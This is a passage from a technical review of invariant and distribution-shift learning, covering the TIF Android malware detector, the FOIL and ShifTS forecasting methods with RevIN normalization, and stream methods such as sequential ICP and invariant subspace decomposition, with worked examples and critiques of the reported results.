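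The penalty helps more in later years. Adding it to the first contrastive stage raises the score by 0.018 in 2019 and 0.027 in 2021. By 2023 the first stage alone is no better than ERM, but with the penalty it is 0.024 better than ERM. This pattern is consistent with the penalty removing features that fail only after some time.

Two other comparisons weaken this reading. In 2023, a second round of contrastive training without any penalty scores 0.658, close to the penalty's 0.662, so the late gain may come largely from having a second stage of some kind. When both contrastive stages are in place, the penalty's benefit peaks at 0.044 in 2018. From 2020 to 2023 it is never more than 0.007, and in 2021 it is slightly negative. For comparison, the full method's scores varied by 0.004 to 0.011 between training runs.

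Zheng and colleagues did not test the penalty without contrastive training, so their results do not show whether an IRM-style penalty would help an ordinary detector. The choice of environments also matters, since quarterly environments did better than monthly ones from 2019 onwards.

### Known families, new families and retraining

Malware can drift when an existing family changes its code or a new family appears. Zheng and colleagues give the example of Airpush, a family that forces advertisements on users. A version from 2014 used a timer to show a notification every 24 hours. Android 8.0 later restricted such background activity, and a newer version restarts its notifications in response to system events instead. Both versions fetch advertisements over the internet and push them to the user, so a detector could in principle rely on that behaviour.

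To compare the two kinds of drift, Zheng and colleagues divided the test apps by family and then into ten successive segments of equal size.

| Test apps | ERM, first segment | TIF, first segment | ERM, last segment | TIF, last segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families | 0.911 | 0.949 | 0.714 | 0.756 |
| New families | 0.903 | 0.918 | 0.658 | 0.682 |

TIF helps with both known and new malware families, but roughly twice as much with known ones. This makes sense if TIF learns what the families of 2014 have in common over time, since a new family may not share it. However, the study counts malware as known when its family is unidentified. Such samples made up more than half of all malware in 2017 and 2018, and some may belong to new families.

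TIF also reduced the need for retraining. Zheng and colleagues combined it with HCC, a method that regularly selects the apps with the least certain predictions for labelling. They updated the model whenever its F1 score for the next month fell below 0.90, adding 100 labelled apps each time. From 2015 to 2021, HCC needed 65 updates (6,500 labels) by itself and 38 (3,800 labels) with TIF.

This count leaves out the labels needed to calculate the F1 score that triggers an update. In practice nobody would have those labels, and Zheng and colleagues describe the trigger as a tool for analysis only. Even with them, a detector with TIF needed an update about every two months to keep its F1 score near 0.90.

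### What the study means by a stable feature

Zheng and colleagues attribute TIF's success to its use of stable features. They define a feature's *active ratio* r as the share of apps in which it occurs. A feature is stable if its active ratio in every later period is within ε of its ratio in the training data. It is discriminative if its ratios among malware and benign apps differ by at least δ. A *temporally invariant* feature meets both conditions in every period.

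These conditions concern how often the feature occurs, overall and within each class, while the invariance assumption is about P(Y|X), the probability that an app is malware given its features. For example, suppose 10% of apps are malware in every period and a permission occurs at the following rates.

| | Training | Later period A | Later period B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware with the permission | 60% | 24% | 5% |
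| Benign apps with the permission | 10% | 14% | 16.1% |
| All apps with the permission | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Probability of malware, given the permission | 40% | 16% | 3% |

With δ = 0.1, this permission is temporally invariant in both later periods, since its overall ratio stays the same and the two classes always differ by at least ten percentage points. But the probability that an app with the permission is malware falls from 40% to 16% in one period and 3% in the other. In period B the permission has become a sign of a benign app, but this doesn't affect the result because the definition uses the absolute difference. Conversely, if the permission became half as common in both classes, the probability of malware would still be 40%, but the feature would count as unstable for any ε below 0.075.

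TIF's training doesn't use this definition, so the problem affects the explanation of its scores but not the scores themselves. Zheng and colleagues also calculate a contribution score, which multiplies each feature's difference between the classes by its importance to the detector and adds up the results. For known families, TIF's total falls from 32.2 in training to 12.5 in the last segment, and ERM's from 27.2 to 12.0. TIF's score therefore ends at 39% of its initial value and ERM's at 44%, although the paper describes TIF's as slower to decay.

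Their case study of two adware families is more suggestive. TIF gave much weight to features that adware can hardly do without, such as a check for network access. ERM relied more on particular system functions, which a programmer can replace. But the two methods' top features overlap a good deal, and both lists include a standard web address used in Android development that has no obvious connection with malware.

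### Few samples, uncertain dates and attackers who adapt

The scores for 2025 are based on only 116 malicious apps, or about 19 a month, so a single missed app can lower a month's detection rate by five percentage points. The data for that year also contain 3,402 benign apps, which makes malware only 3% of the total, compared with about 10% in most years, and F1 depends on this share. The reported variation between training runs does not include either source of uncertainty. Differences between ERM and TIF in 2015, when the data contained more than 10,000 malicious apps, are much better established.

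The dates may also be wrong. TIF's apps from 2014 to 2018 come from an older collection called Transcendent, which *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) examined in detail. Lorenzo Cavallaro co-authored both that paper and *TIF*. Transcendent selected apps by the date recorded in their code. Attackers can easily alter this date, and Android's newer development tools remove it by default. If TIF's monthly environments inherit such errors, they mix apps from different months and look more alike than they should.

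Chow and colleagues also warn of "temporal luck", in which a method looks good because of the date chosen to divide training from test data. Zheng and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds but always trained on data from 2014, so it is unknown whether TIF would do as well after training on another year, such as 2017.

A more basic limit is that the study covers only *natural drift*, which it defines as change in malware that does not depend on knowledge of the detector. In *adversarial drift*, attackers study the detector and alter their programs to evade it. The distinction is less clear in real data. *REPLICANT* (2026) points out that malware authors constantly adapt to avoid detection, so some of the drift in any archive is a response to detectors. But whoever wrote the archived apps was responding to the antivirus products of the day and had no reason to evade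 TIF.

If attackers adapt, P(Y | invariant features) depends on which features the detector uses. A permission may have kept its relationship to malware for ten years because no detector gave it much weight, and that relationship may break once a detector does. Features that malware cannot work without are safer, but past stability isn't enough to identify them. *More Is Never Less* (2026) notes that many types of detector, including some designed for drift, use the same feature list as DeepDrebin, and that an earlier study produced an evasive variant of every malware sample in all the configurations it tried. TIF has not been tested against those attacks.

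### Other records of malware drift

Independent studies confirm that detectors age quickly, though the rates they report differ. In *Moirae* (2026), the accuracy of one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and found a much steeper fall than Zheng and colleagues did. A neural network using features similar to DeepDrebin's had an average F1 of 0.91 in 2014, 0.43 in 2016–2017 and 0.28 in 2018–2025.

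The scores are not directly comparable because the two teams selected apps and features differently. Chow and colleagues found that such choices strongly affect scores. Five detectors all scored higher on one collection of apps than on another, although both collections covered 2014 to 2018 and followed the same published rules for fair testing.

In *McNdroid*, the neural network's AUC fell from 0.97 in 2014 to 0.81 in 2018–2025, much less than its F1 did. The network therefore still ranked most malware above most benign apps. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the cut-off above which the detector reports malware, so some of the lost F1 probably reflects an outdated cut-off. A modest number of new labels would be enough to choose a new one, which is a more direct fix than an invariance penalty.

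Kamol and colleagues also found that benign apps had changed more than malware had, especially in their code structure. P(Y|X) depends on both classes, although Zheng and colleagues describe drift mainly as the evolution of malware. In the permission example, if malware stays the same and the share of benign apps with the permission rises from 10% to 30%, the probability that an app with the permission is malware falls from 40% to 18%. A detector that correctly learned what malware needs to do can still become outdated if benign apps start to do the same things.

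Known families drift as well. *AndroTruth* (2025) kept the set of families fixed and still found that programs for identifying a sample's family did far worse on later samples than in tests that mixed the years. *CITADEL* (2025) describes malware drift as often abrupt and unpredictable. For example, a year of data from 2014 could not have reflected the effects of Android 8.0, which came out in 2017.

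None of these studies tested an invariant method, so TIF's results still need independent confirmation. Kamol and colleagues tested HCC, the retraining method that TIF was combined with, using up to 400 new labels a month. HCC's score fell from 0.96 in 2014 to 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in 2018–2025. It did far better than the detectors without new labels, but monthly retraining did not stop the decline.

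*Moirae* uses AI agents to run each app and judge its behaviour, without training on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021, although by 2021 it missed almost a quarter of the malware. A program's behaviour may well be more stable than the details of its code. But if the underlying AI models were trained on material published after 2021, that material may have included information about the test malware, which a detector trained only on past apps would not have.

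## Forecasting experiments with incomplete inputs

A forecasting model receives only past data, whereas a malware detector receives the complete app it classifies. The forecasting model's input is a *lookback window*, such as the last 36 weeks of influenza figures, and its target is the *horizon*, the values over the following weeks. The input may also contain *covariates*, other series recorded over the same period, such as temperature.

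Past values rarely determine the future values a model has to predict. Liu and colleagues list new epidemics, sudden temperature changes and policy adjustments among the causes that can be missing from the input window. Some of these were never recorded, while others, such as next week's cold spell, are in the dataset but happen after the window ends. *QuantFlow* (2026) tested a general forecasting model on kinds of data absent from its training and found influenza the hardest to predict. The paper attributes this to irregular outbreaks, new strains, public-health interventions and changes in behaviour and reporting, which past values alone cannot fully capture.

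Liu and colleagues argue that unmodified invariant-learning methods do not suit time series, because unobserved causes can make P(Y|X) unstable. Their method, FOIL (2024), adds an assumption about how these causes act. It also includes RevIN, a simpler technique that does not use invariant learning, so judging FOIL's results requires knowing what RevIN achieves by itself.

### Normalizing each window

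The level of a series can change a lot over the years. A network trained on values between 20 and 40 may later receive values above 500, where it has learned nothing. RevIN, short for reversible instance normalization, removes the level and spread of each window and restores them afterwards (Kim et al. (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift*). With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the lookback window x, and f for the network, the calculation is

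x̃ = (x − μ) / σ

ŷ = σ · f(x̃) + μ

For example, the window (20, 30, 40) has mean 30 and standard deviation 10, so it becomes (−1, 0, 1). If the network returns 2, the forecast is 2 · 10 + 30 = 50. The window (520, 530, 540) also becomes (−1, 0, 1), so its forecast is 2 · 10 + 530 = 550.

RevIN deals with changes in P(X) and assumes that a window's level and spread do not affect how the series continues relative to them. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) gives saturation as a counterexample. Suppose a clinic can see at most 100 patients a day. The window (20, 30, 40) is followed by 50, but (80, 90, 100) is followed by another 100. Normalization turns both windows into (−1, 0, 1), so the level becomes an unobserved cause even though the clinic recorded it. The right outputs are 2 for the first window and 1 for the second. A network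 trained on equal numbers of each returns 1.5, which gives forecasts of 45 and 105.

Berthelier and colleagues tested RevIN on customers and dates that were not in the training data, predicting 24 values from the previous 168. Compared with ordinary normalization, which uses one mean and standard deviation for the whole training set, RevIN reduced the squared error from 23.55 to 0.93 on electricity use and from 2.35 to 1.31 on solar power, but raised it from 6.51 to 7.30 on road traffic. The traffic data had shifted little before normalization, and normalizing each window made the training and test data less alike. The learned rescaling and shift in the original method made practically no difference.

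*Noise or Signal?* (2025) found the opposite on electricity data. Adding RevIN to DLinear, a simple linear forecasting model, raised its error by 683% on 96-step forecasts. The paper attributes the increase to extreme values and abrupt changes, which distort a window's mean and standard deviation. Berthelier and colleagues had removed customers with many missing readings and windows of constant values, whose standard deviation is zero. That cleaning may explain part of the disagreement, though the two studies also used different models.

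### Causes that only shift and rescale

FOIL starts from the part of the horizon that the inputs do determine, here called D. Z again stands for the unobserved causes. Liu and colleagues assume that

Y = a(Z) · D + b(Z)

where a(Z) and b(Z) are single numbers that apply to every step of the horizon. An epidemic may thus double all the values in the next four weeks, or add the same amount to each, but it may not begin in the third week.

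Under this assumption, one can remove the effect of Z from the training loss. FOIL normalizes the actual horizon and the forecast, each by its own mean and standard deviation, and averages the squared difference between them. This loss equals 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between forecast and outcome within the horizon, so it depends only on the shape of the forecast. RevIN, by contrast, uses the mean and standard deviation of the lookback window, which are available when the model is in use.

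For example, let the predictable part of a four-week horizon be (1, 2, 3, 2), and suppose that the network forecasts it perfectly.

| Unobserved cause | Actual values | Squared error | FOIL's normalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubles every value and adds 3 | 5, 7, 9, 7 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Adds 4 from the third week | 1, 2, 7, 6 | 8 | 0.34 |
| Reverses the pattern | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 4 |

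In the first two rows, the actual values and the forecast both normalize to (−1.41, 0, 1.41, 0). Ordinary training would penalize the network heavily in the second row for missing something its inputs did not contain, while FOIL does not penalize it at all.

In the third row the cause changes the shape, so the assumption fails. The loss is positive although the network has learned everything there was to learn, and further training fits it more closely to the shape of one epidemic. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing the horizon into segments. Two segments of two weeks would work here, since the added amount is constant within each. But choosing them would require knowing when the epidemic began, and normalizing two values preserves only whether the second is higher or lower than the first.

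The last row satisfies the formula, with a(Z) = −1 and b(Z) = 4, but it has the highest possible loss. Dividing by a standard deviation removes only positive rescaling, so the method needs a(Z) to be positive. *NoRIN* (2026) makes a similar criticism of RevIN and its successors, that shifting and scaling cannot reshape a distribution.

The normalized loss also does not depend on the forecast's level. It would be zero for (101, 102, 103, 102) as well, so FOIL adds the ordinary squared error with an adjustable weight, which brings back some of the influence of Z. FOIL does not predict a(Z) or b(Z) for a new window, so if an unrecorded epidemic doubles the next horizon and adds 3, its forecast still has a mean squared error of 25.5. It can only prevent past epidemics from distorting what the network learns. A fixed correction would not help much either. Berthelier and colleagues found that the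 shift in the mean between window and horizon, relative to the window's standard deviation, varied over time even for a single customer.

### Environments made of neighbouring times

Forecasting datasets seldom come with environment labels, and no method can infer environments from pooled data without further information. FOIL supplies some by assuming that neighbouring times usually belong to the same environment. After giving each window a random label, it repeats four steps:

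1. Train the network on the current environments.
2. Keep the network's features fixed and fit a separate final layer for each environment.
3. Move each window to the environment whose final layer has the lowest normalized loss on it.
4. Replace each label with the most common one among the windows shortly before and after it.

If five successive windows have the labels 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, the fourth step changes the middle one to 1. Training in the first step minimizes

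average over e of Rᵉ + λ₁ · R_ERM + λ₂ · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

where Rᵉ is the normalized loss in environment e and R_ERM is the ordinary squared error. The last term is the V-REx penalty on differences between environments, applied to the normalized loss.

The third step sorts windows by their outcomes, so even in pure noise it can create false environments, such as one of rising windows and one of falling windows. The vote among neighbours should limit this, because noise rarely forms long runs. The paper's ablation tests, which remove one part of a method at a time, fit this explanation. FOIL did better than a version with a single environment, in which the invariance penalty has no effect, but without the vote its errors were larger than that version's on all four datasets.

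Liu and colleagues used FOIL to divide influenza data into two environments. Winters and the H1N1 pandemic of 2009–2010 fell mainly in one and summers in the other, which they consider a sensible division. However, they also give a new epidemic as an example of an unobserved cause. If an epidemic makes one environment harder to predict, V-REx will penalize the difference in error between the two, even when the network uses only stable features.

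### How much of the gain comes from normalization

Liu and colleagues compared FOIL with other methods using Informer, a forecasting network from 2021. The table lists squared errors for forecasts 96 steps ahead. One dataset contains daily exchange rates, and the other two contain hourly oil temperatures of electricity transformers in two Chinese counties. IRM and V-REx used equal-length periods of the training data as environments.

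| Method | Exchange rates | Transformers, county 1 | Transformers, county 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.782 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
| V-REx | 0.781 | 0.874 | 3.238 |
| IRM | 0.716 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| EIIL | 0.540 | 0.673 | 1.252 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| IRM and RevIN | 0.160 | 0.105 | 0.234 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 0.088 | 0.210 |

On exchange rates, FOIL reduces the error by 0.646 compared with ERM, and RevIN alone reduces it by 0.613, or 95% as much. On the transformer data, RevIN alone achieves 98% and 99% of FOIL's reduction. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require invariant learning. Adding IRM to RevIN improves the exchange-rate error by only 0.009. NST, another normalization method, feeds the removed mean and standard deviation back into the network and reached an error of 0.151. The paper's influenza comparison is not usable here because it appears to mix 12-week and 16-week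 forecasts.

FOIL still has the lowest error in every column, and its exchange-rate error is about 20% below RevIN's. This difference reflects the combined effect of the normalized loss, the inferred environments and the penalty. In the ablations, removing the normalized loss increased error the most, so the penalty probably accounts for the smaller part. The abstract's "gains of up to 85%" come from adding FOIL, which includes RevIN, to a network that had neither. For PatchTST, a newer network that already normalizes its windows, FOIL reduced error by an average of 31% on exchange rates, 27% on influenza and about 10% on each transformer dataset.

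The normalized loss may also help for a reason unrelated to unobserved causes. Berthelier and colleagues kept RevIN but calculated the training loss on values normalized by the lookback window's mean and standard deviation. This reduced the error from 0.93 to 0.59 on electricity use but made almost no difference on solar power or traffic. They suspect that windows with small values otherwise count for too little in training. FOIL's loss also puts all windows on the same scale, and Liu and colleagues did not compare it with this simpler alternative.

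### Exchange rates and the last known value

The comparison also lacks the simplest forecast, which repeats the last known value. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) says that this is theoretically the best forecast for a random walk, a series whose steps are independent noise, and that one cannot judge a complex model without it. *Data Augmentation Policy Search for Long-Term Forecasting* (2024) suggests that a random walk dominates the exchange-rate dataset that Liu and colleagues used.

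Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran this check in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* and found that, for forecasts 96 days ahead, repeating the last value had an error of 0.081, compared with 0.847 for Informer and 0.148 for the best of five transformer networks. These errors are averages over all eight currencies, while FOIL's 0.136 is for a single target, so the two are not directly comparable. The averages still show that Informer trained by ERM is a very weak baseline on these data.

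Normalization can help on a random walk even if the network learns nothing. If each daily step has variance s², repeating the last value for the next 96 days gives an average squared error of 48.5s², which is the optimum. A network with RevIN that always returns 0 forecasts the mean of the last 96 days, and its error is about 80s², or 65% higher. A forecast fixed at the average of the training period does far worse, because its error keeps growing as the series moves away from that average. Much of the fall from 0.782 to 0.169 could come from this effect.

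Later work on a single exchange rate had similar results. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), which studies the Canadian and US dollars, linear regression was the only model to beat the random walk significantly, and the gain was modest. Random forests and boosted trees did not beat it significantly. Exchange rates are thus a poor test of whether a method finds stable features, since there may be hardly any beyond the last value.

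### Learning from later covariates

*Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) takes a different approach to missing information. All three researchers also worked on FOIL. In training, their method, ShifTS, uses covariates from the horizon as well as from the window. If next week's temperature affects next week's influenza cases, P(Y | past and future temperature) may be more stable than P(Y | past temperature).

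Future covariates are unavailable when the model is in use, so ShifTS learns to predict a summary of them. For each covariate, the summary works as follows:

1. Join the lookback window of length L to the horizon of length H, and cut the result into all L + 1 overlapping slices of length H.
2. Give each slice a learned weight, the same at every date.
3. Set weights below the average to zero and rescale the rest.
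4. Add up the weighted slices to get the *surrogate*.

Suppose L = 3, H = 2 and the covariate's values are x₁ to x₅, of which x₄ and x₅ lie in the future. The slices are (x₁, x₂), (x₂, x₃), (x₃, x₄) and (x₄, x₅). If their weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first two drop out and the other two are rescaled to 0.43 and 0.57. The surrogate is 0.43 · (x₃, x₄) + 0.57 · (x₄, x₅), which represents an effect partly delayed by one step.

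A forecasting network predicts both this surrogate and the target from the past, and a small second network turns the predicted surrogate into a correction to the target forecast. RevIN normalizes everything beforehand and reverses the normalization afterwards. Training minimizes the sum of the surrogate and target errors.

Zhao and colleagues call the highly weighted slices invariant patterns, meaning that they contribute to the target at all dates. But the method doesn't divide the data into environments or penalise differences between periods, so a relationship that held for three quarters of the training period and then reversed could still get a high weight. In the published pseudocode, the weights also affect only the surrogate's error. Training would then favour slices that are easy to predict, such as those entirely in the past, whether or not they help with the target. Unless the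 actual code differs, it is unclear how the weights could identify stable causes.

### What ShifTS adds to normalization

The experiments test six forecasting networks on influenza data, exchange rates and four datasets from electrical transformers. Zhao and colleagues left out traffic, electricity and weather data because these had shifted too little. With iTransformer, one of the strongest networks, ShifTS reduced the average error by 14% on influenza, 15% on exchange rates and about 5% on each transformer dataset. It often reduced the error of older networks without normalization by more than 70%.

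The comparison with other methods used Crossformer, a network from 2023. The table lists squared errors averaged over four horizons, from 24 to 60 weeks for influenza and from 96 to 720 steps for the other datasets. SAN is a normalization method that splits the window into slices and predicts the mean and standard deviation of future slices.

| Method | Influenza | Exchange rates | Transformers, county 1 | Transformers, county 2 |
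|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| SAN | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| FOIL | 0.735 | 0.497 | 0.081 | 0.206 |
| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

RevIN again achieves at least 95% of the total reduction on every dataset. Since ShifTS contains RevIN, the difference between those two rows measures what the surrogate adds. The difference is 18% on influenza, 11% and 5% on the transformer data, and 1% on exchange rates. On exchange rates, SAN alone scores 0.415, which is better than ShifTS, and replacing RevIN with SAN inside ShifTS improves this only to 0.407.

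FOIL's advantage over RevIN, clear with Informer, disappears here on two of the four datasets. On exchange rates FOIL is slightly worse. Except on influenza, where the horizons differ, FOIL's errors match the averages of those in its original paper, so Zhao and colleagues seem to have reused those results rather than run FOIL again. The ERM baseline did change. Averaged over the same four horizons, Crossformer's exchange-rate error is 1.29 in the FOIL paper and 0.82 in this one. That gap between two runs of the same baseline is larger than any difference between the normalized methods in the table.

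The ablation test covers only exchange-rate forecasts 96 days ahead. With three networks, the full method had a lower error than versions without RevIN or without the surrogate. For Crossformer, normalization helped more than the surrogate did. For PatchTST and iTransformer, which already normalize their inputs, the surrogate helped more than switching to RevIN.

Independent replications of FOIL or ShifTS are hard to find. *Towards Generalizable PDE Dynamics Forecasting via Physics-Guided Invariant Learning* (2025) has the closest test by another group, which fine-tuned a large forecasting model on electrical transformer temperatures with a different invariant objective. One measure of error fell by 25% compared with the same model before fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data might have done as well.

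### When predicting the missing inputs helps

ShifTS computes the predicted surrogate from the lookback window, so the predicted surrogate contains no information that the window lacks. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, forecasting the target directly would be at least as good. Predicting the surrogate first can help only by making better use of limited data.

As a linear example, suppose next week's influenza figure is Y = X + U, where X is next week's temperature effect and U is noise with variance 4. X is the sum of a part that is predictable from the past 36 weeks and a part that is not, each with variance 1. Past weeks affect Y only through X, and there are 500 training cases.

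| Forecasting method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Predict Y directly from the 36 past values | about 5.36 |
| Predict X from the past values, then Y from X | about 5.08 |
| Predict Y from the true future X | about 4.01 |

Even the ideal forecast from past values has an error of 5, which comes from the noise U and the unpredictable part of X. Direct forecasting adds 0.36 because it estimates 36 coefficients from a noisy target. The two-step method estimates them from X, which is much less noisy than Y, and then needs only one coefficient for the effect of X on Y. This avoids most of the estimation error. The method can't get close to 4, because that would require knowing next week's temperature. A weather forecast could supply some of that information, because it draws on measurements outside the window.

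Predicting the inputs first is therefore worthwhile if the covariates are easier to predict than the target, carry most of the past's influence on the target, and have a stable effect on it. If that effect changes, both methods become outdated. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that predicting all future covariates can be as hard as predicting the target, but argue that the surrogate is easier to predict because it contains only part of them.

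They also tested when ShifTS helps most, and found larger gains on datasets where future covariates share more information with the future target (p = 0.012). This shared information measures how useful the covariates would be if a forecaster knew them, but not how well a forecaster can predict them. In the exchange-rate data, for example, the covariates are the other seven currencies, which tend to move with the target, so knowing their future values would help a great deal. But if they are close to random walks too, predicting them is about as hard as predicting the target.

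The exchange-rate results are mixed on this point. The surrogate's 1% gain with Crossformer is consistent with unpredictable covariates. The gains of 15% with iTransformer and 21% with PatchTST suggest otherwise, but those two networks started from higher errors than Crossformer with RevIN. With ShifTS, their average errors were 0.47 and 0.42, no better than Crossformer's 0.415 with SAN and no surrogate.

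The approach is better suited to forecasting transformer temperatures, because the covariates are electricity loads, which usually follow a daily cycle. It is least suited to forecasting a new epidemic. If no recorded covariate reflects the outbreak before it begins, ShifTS cannot predict it, and FOIL can only keep earlier outbreaks from distorting the training.

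## Learning from a stream with few recent labels

If a relationship changes in a way that past data could not reveal, a model needs labels from the new period. These are hard to get in a *data stream*, where cases arrive one after another. The boundaries between environments are not marked, so the analyst has to cut the stream into windows, as Wild-Time did. A period with a stable relationship may contain only a few dozen cases. Labels may also come late. For example, a bank may wait years to learn whether a customer repays a five-year loan.

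### How much of the past to use

The simplest way to adapt is to train only on the last w labelled cases. A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one mixes different relationships. For a linear model, a simplified bound on the error added by both problems is

p·s²/w + (d·w)²

Here p is the number of coefficients, s² is the variance of the noise in Y, and d is the most that the correct prediction can change from one case to the next. The first term comes from noise and the second from drift. The oldest case in the window is w steps old, so the correct prediction may have changed by up to d·w since then.

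Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, cite a proof that no method can guarantee an error below p·s²/w from w cases, even without drift. This bound is only a rough guide, because ordinary least squares comes close to it only when w is several times larger than p.

The table uses s² = 1 and d = 0.01.

| Window w | Noise term, p = 20 | Drift term | Total, p = 20 | Total, p = 4 |
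|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 46 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 4.02 |

The best window is the cube root of p·s²/(2d²). With 20 coefficients, it is about 46 cases and the bound is about 0.65. If 16 of the coefficients never change and a long history has already determined them, only four must adapt, so the best window shrinks to about 27 cases and the bound to about 0.22. Knowing which part of a relationship is stable therefore helps even if the rest keeps drifting.

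### Finding stable inputs without known environments

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) has to know the environments that it compares. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, adapted it to data that have only a time order. They call a set S of inputs invariant if, at every time t,

Y_t = μ + X_t^S β + ε_t

with the same μ and β throughout and independent, normally distributed noise of constant variance. The inputs themselves may change in any way and at any time. The procedure is:

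1. Regress Y on the inputs in S, using the whole record, and compute the residuals.
2. Divide the residuals by the square root of their sum of squares.
3. Calculate a statistic that measures how much the residuals' behaviour varies over time.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with simulated normal noise in place of Y, and reject S if the real statistic exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated ones.
5. Return the inputs that appear in every set not rejected.

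If S is invariant, the regression removes β and the division removes the size of the noise, so the simulation does not depend on either. The rate of false rejections is therefore correct for any statistic, and the choice of statistic affects only which changes the test can detect. ICP's guarantee against returning inputs from outside the true set also holds.

Whether a change is detected can depend on the statistic used, as an example in the paper shows. Let Y = X + noise for the first 100 cases and Y = −X + noise for the next 100. The pooled regression has a slope of about 0, and its residuals have the same mean and variance in both halves, so a plot of the residuals over time shows no obvious change. Regressing the residuals on X separately in each half reveals the change, with slopes of 1 and −1.

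Pfister and colleagues advise against running a change-point detector first and passing the resulting segments to ordinary ICP. Detecting changes from the inputs can invalidate the guarantee, and using only Y may miss changes in the inputs. Their method instead compares many pairs of segments from a grid of possible boundaries and combines the differences into one statistic. The simulation then corrects for the number of comparisons.

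Sequential ICP handles missing boundaries but does not adapt to drift. If the process that produces Y changes, the method should reject every set and return nothing. Like ordinary ICP, it also returns nothing if the inputs never change. With hidden common causes, it may return indirect causes of Y as well as direct ones.

### A fixed part and a changing part

Sequential ICP keeps or drops whole inputs, but a relationship can be partly stable even if no single input's coefficient is. Suppose that

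Y = (2 + c_t)·X₁ + (2 − c_t)·X₂ + noise

where c_t changes over time. Both coefficients drift. However, the same equation can be written as

Y = 2·(X₁ + X₂) + c_t·(X₁ − X₂) + noise

The sum X₁ + X₂ always has a weight of 2, and only the weight of the difference changes. Lazzaretto and colleagues' method, *invariant subspace decomposition* (ISD), searches for such combinations. It splits the coefficients γ_t into a fixed part β and a changing part δ_t, which lie in perpendicular subspaces of the input space.

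The method requires the inputs' components along the fixed directions to be uncorrelated with those along the changing directions:

Cov(fixed component of X_t, changing component of X_t) = 0 at every time t

In the example, this means that X₁ and X₂ always have equal variances, so regressing Y on their sum alone gives a weight of 2 whatever c_t is. If X₁ and X₂ were independent with variances of 3 and 1, the same regression would give 2 + 0.5·c_t, and the weight that was supposed to stay fixed would drift with c_t.

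ISD estimates the two parts in five steps:

1. Cut the history into windows and estimate the covariance matrix of the inputs in each.
2. Find a single rotation of the inputs that divides the new directions into groups, with almost no correlation between groups in any window. This is called joint block diagonalization.
3. Estimate the coefficients in each window and average them. Classify a group as fixed if its average coefficients leave errors that are almost uncorrelated with its predictions across the windows.
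4. Estimate β with one regression on the whole history, using only the fixed directions.
5. Subtract the fixed prediction from the recent labels, and regress what remains on the changing directions to estimate δ_t.

The second step works only if the covariances contain enough information. If X₁ and X₂ had equal variances and were never correlated, every pair of perpendicular directions would be uncorrelated, and the inputs could not be used to identify the sum and the difference. The covariances contain enough information if, at some time, the variances along the main axes of the data all differ.

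### What ISD guarantees and how it performed

Without recent labels, ISD stops after the fourth step and predicts from β alone. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that this is the best worst-case choice if the changing part can take any value. In the example, a predictor that also gave the difference a weight of 1 would do better than β alone when c_t is above 0.5 and worse when it is below.

With m recent labels and n historical ones, the bound on the added error is roughly

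s² · (number of fixed directions)/n + s² · (number of changing directions)/m

apart from constant factors. A regression on the recent labels alone cannot guarantee less than s²·p/m. In the example with 20 coefficients, 6,000 historical cases would reduce the contribution of the 16 fixed ones to about 0.003, which justifies treating them as known. The theorem assumes that the directions are known exactly and that the relationship does not change within the recent window, so it has no drift term.

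In simulations with seven fixed and three changing directions, ISD was clearly more accurate than ordinary regression when the recent window had 15 or 20 cases, and about equally accurate when it had 100. In a separate test without recent labels, the changing coefficients moved outside their historical range. Regression on the pooled history then did worse than a constant prediction, while the fixed part remained useful if the history was long enough. Lazzaretto and colleagues consider the search for the directions the method's main weakness, because it is sensitive to noise and needs a long history.

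They also tested ISD on a physical device, a tunnel in which light from a main source passes through two polarizing filters before reaching a sensor. The main source's effect on the sensor depends on the angle between the filters, which the model was not given. The effects of two small lamps near the sensor do not depend on the angle. The table lists the share of variance explained, which is negative if a predictor does worse than a constant.

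| Predictor | First 7,000 measurements | Last 1,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on the history | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Maximin, which optimizes the worst historical period | 0.477 | −2.194 |
| Fixed part of ISD | 0.019 | 0.062 |

The angle was much smaller in the last 1,000 measurements, and the error variance of ordinary regression was almost 12 times that of a constant prediction. ISD avoided this failure but explained only 6% of the variance, because most of the light comes from the main source. ISD found only one fixed direction, although the tunnel's design suggests two. The brightness of the second lamp happened to be slightly correlated (−0.11) with that of the main source, which may have been enough to violate the covariance condition. After adapting to eight recent measurements, ISD did slightly better than ordinary regression fitted to the same eight. A large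 gain was unlikely because ISD had found only one fixed direction out of three.

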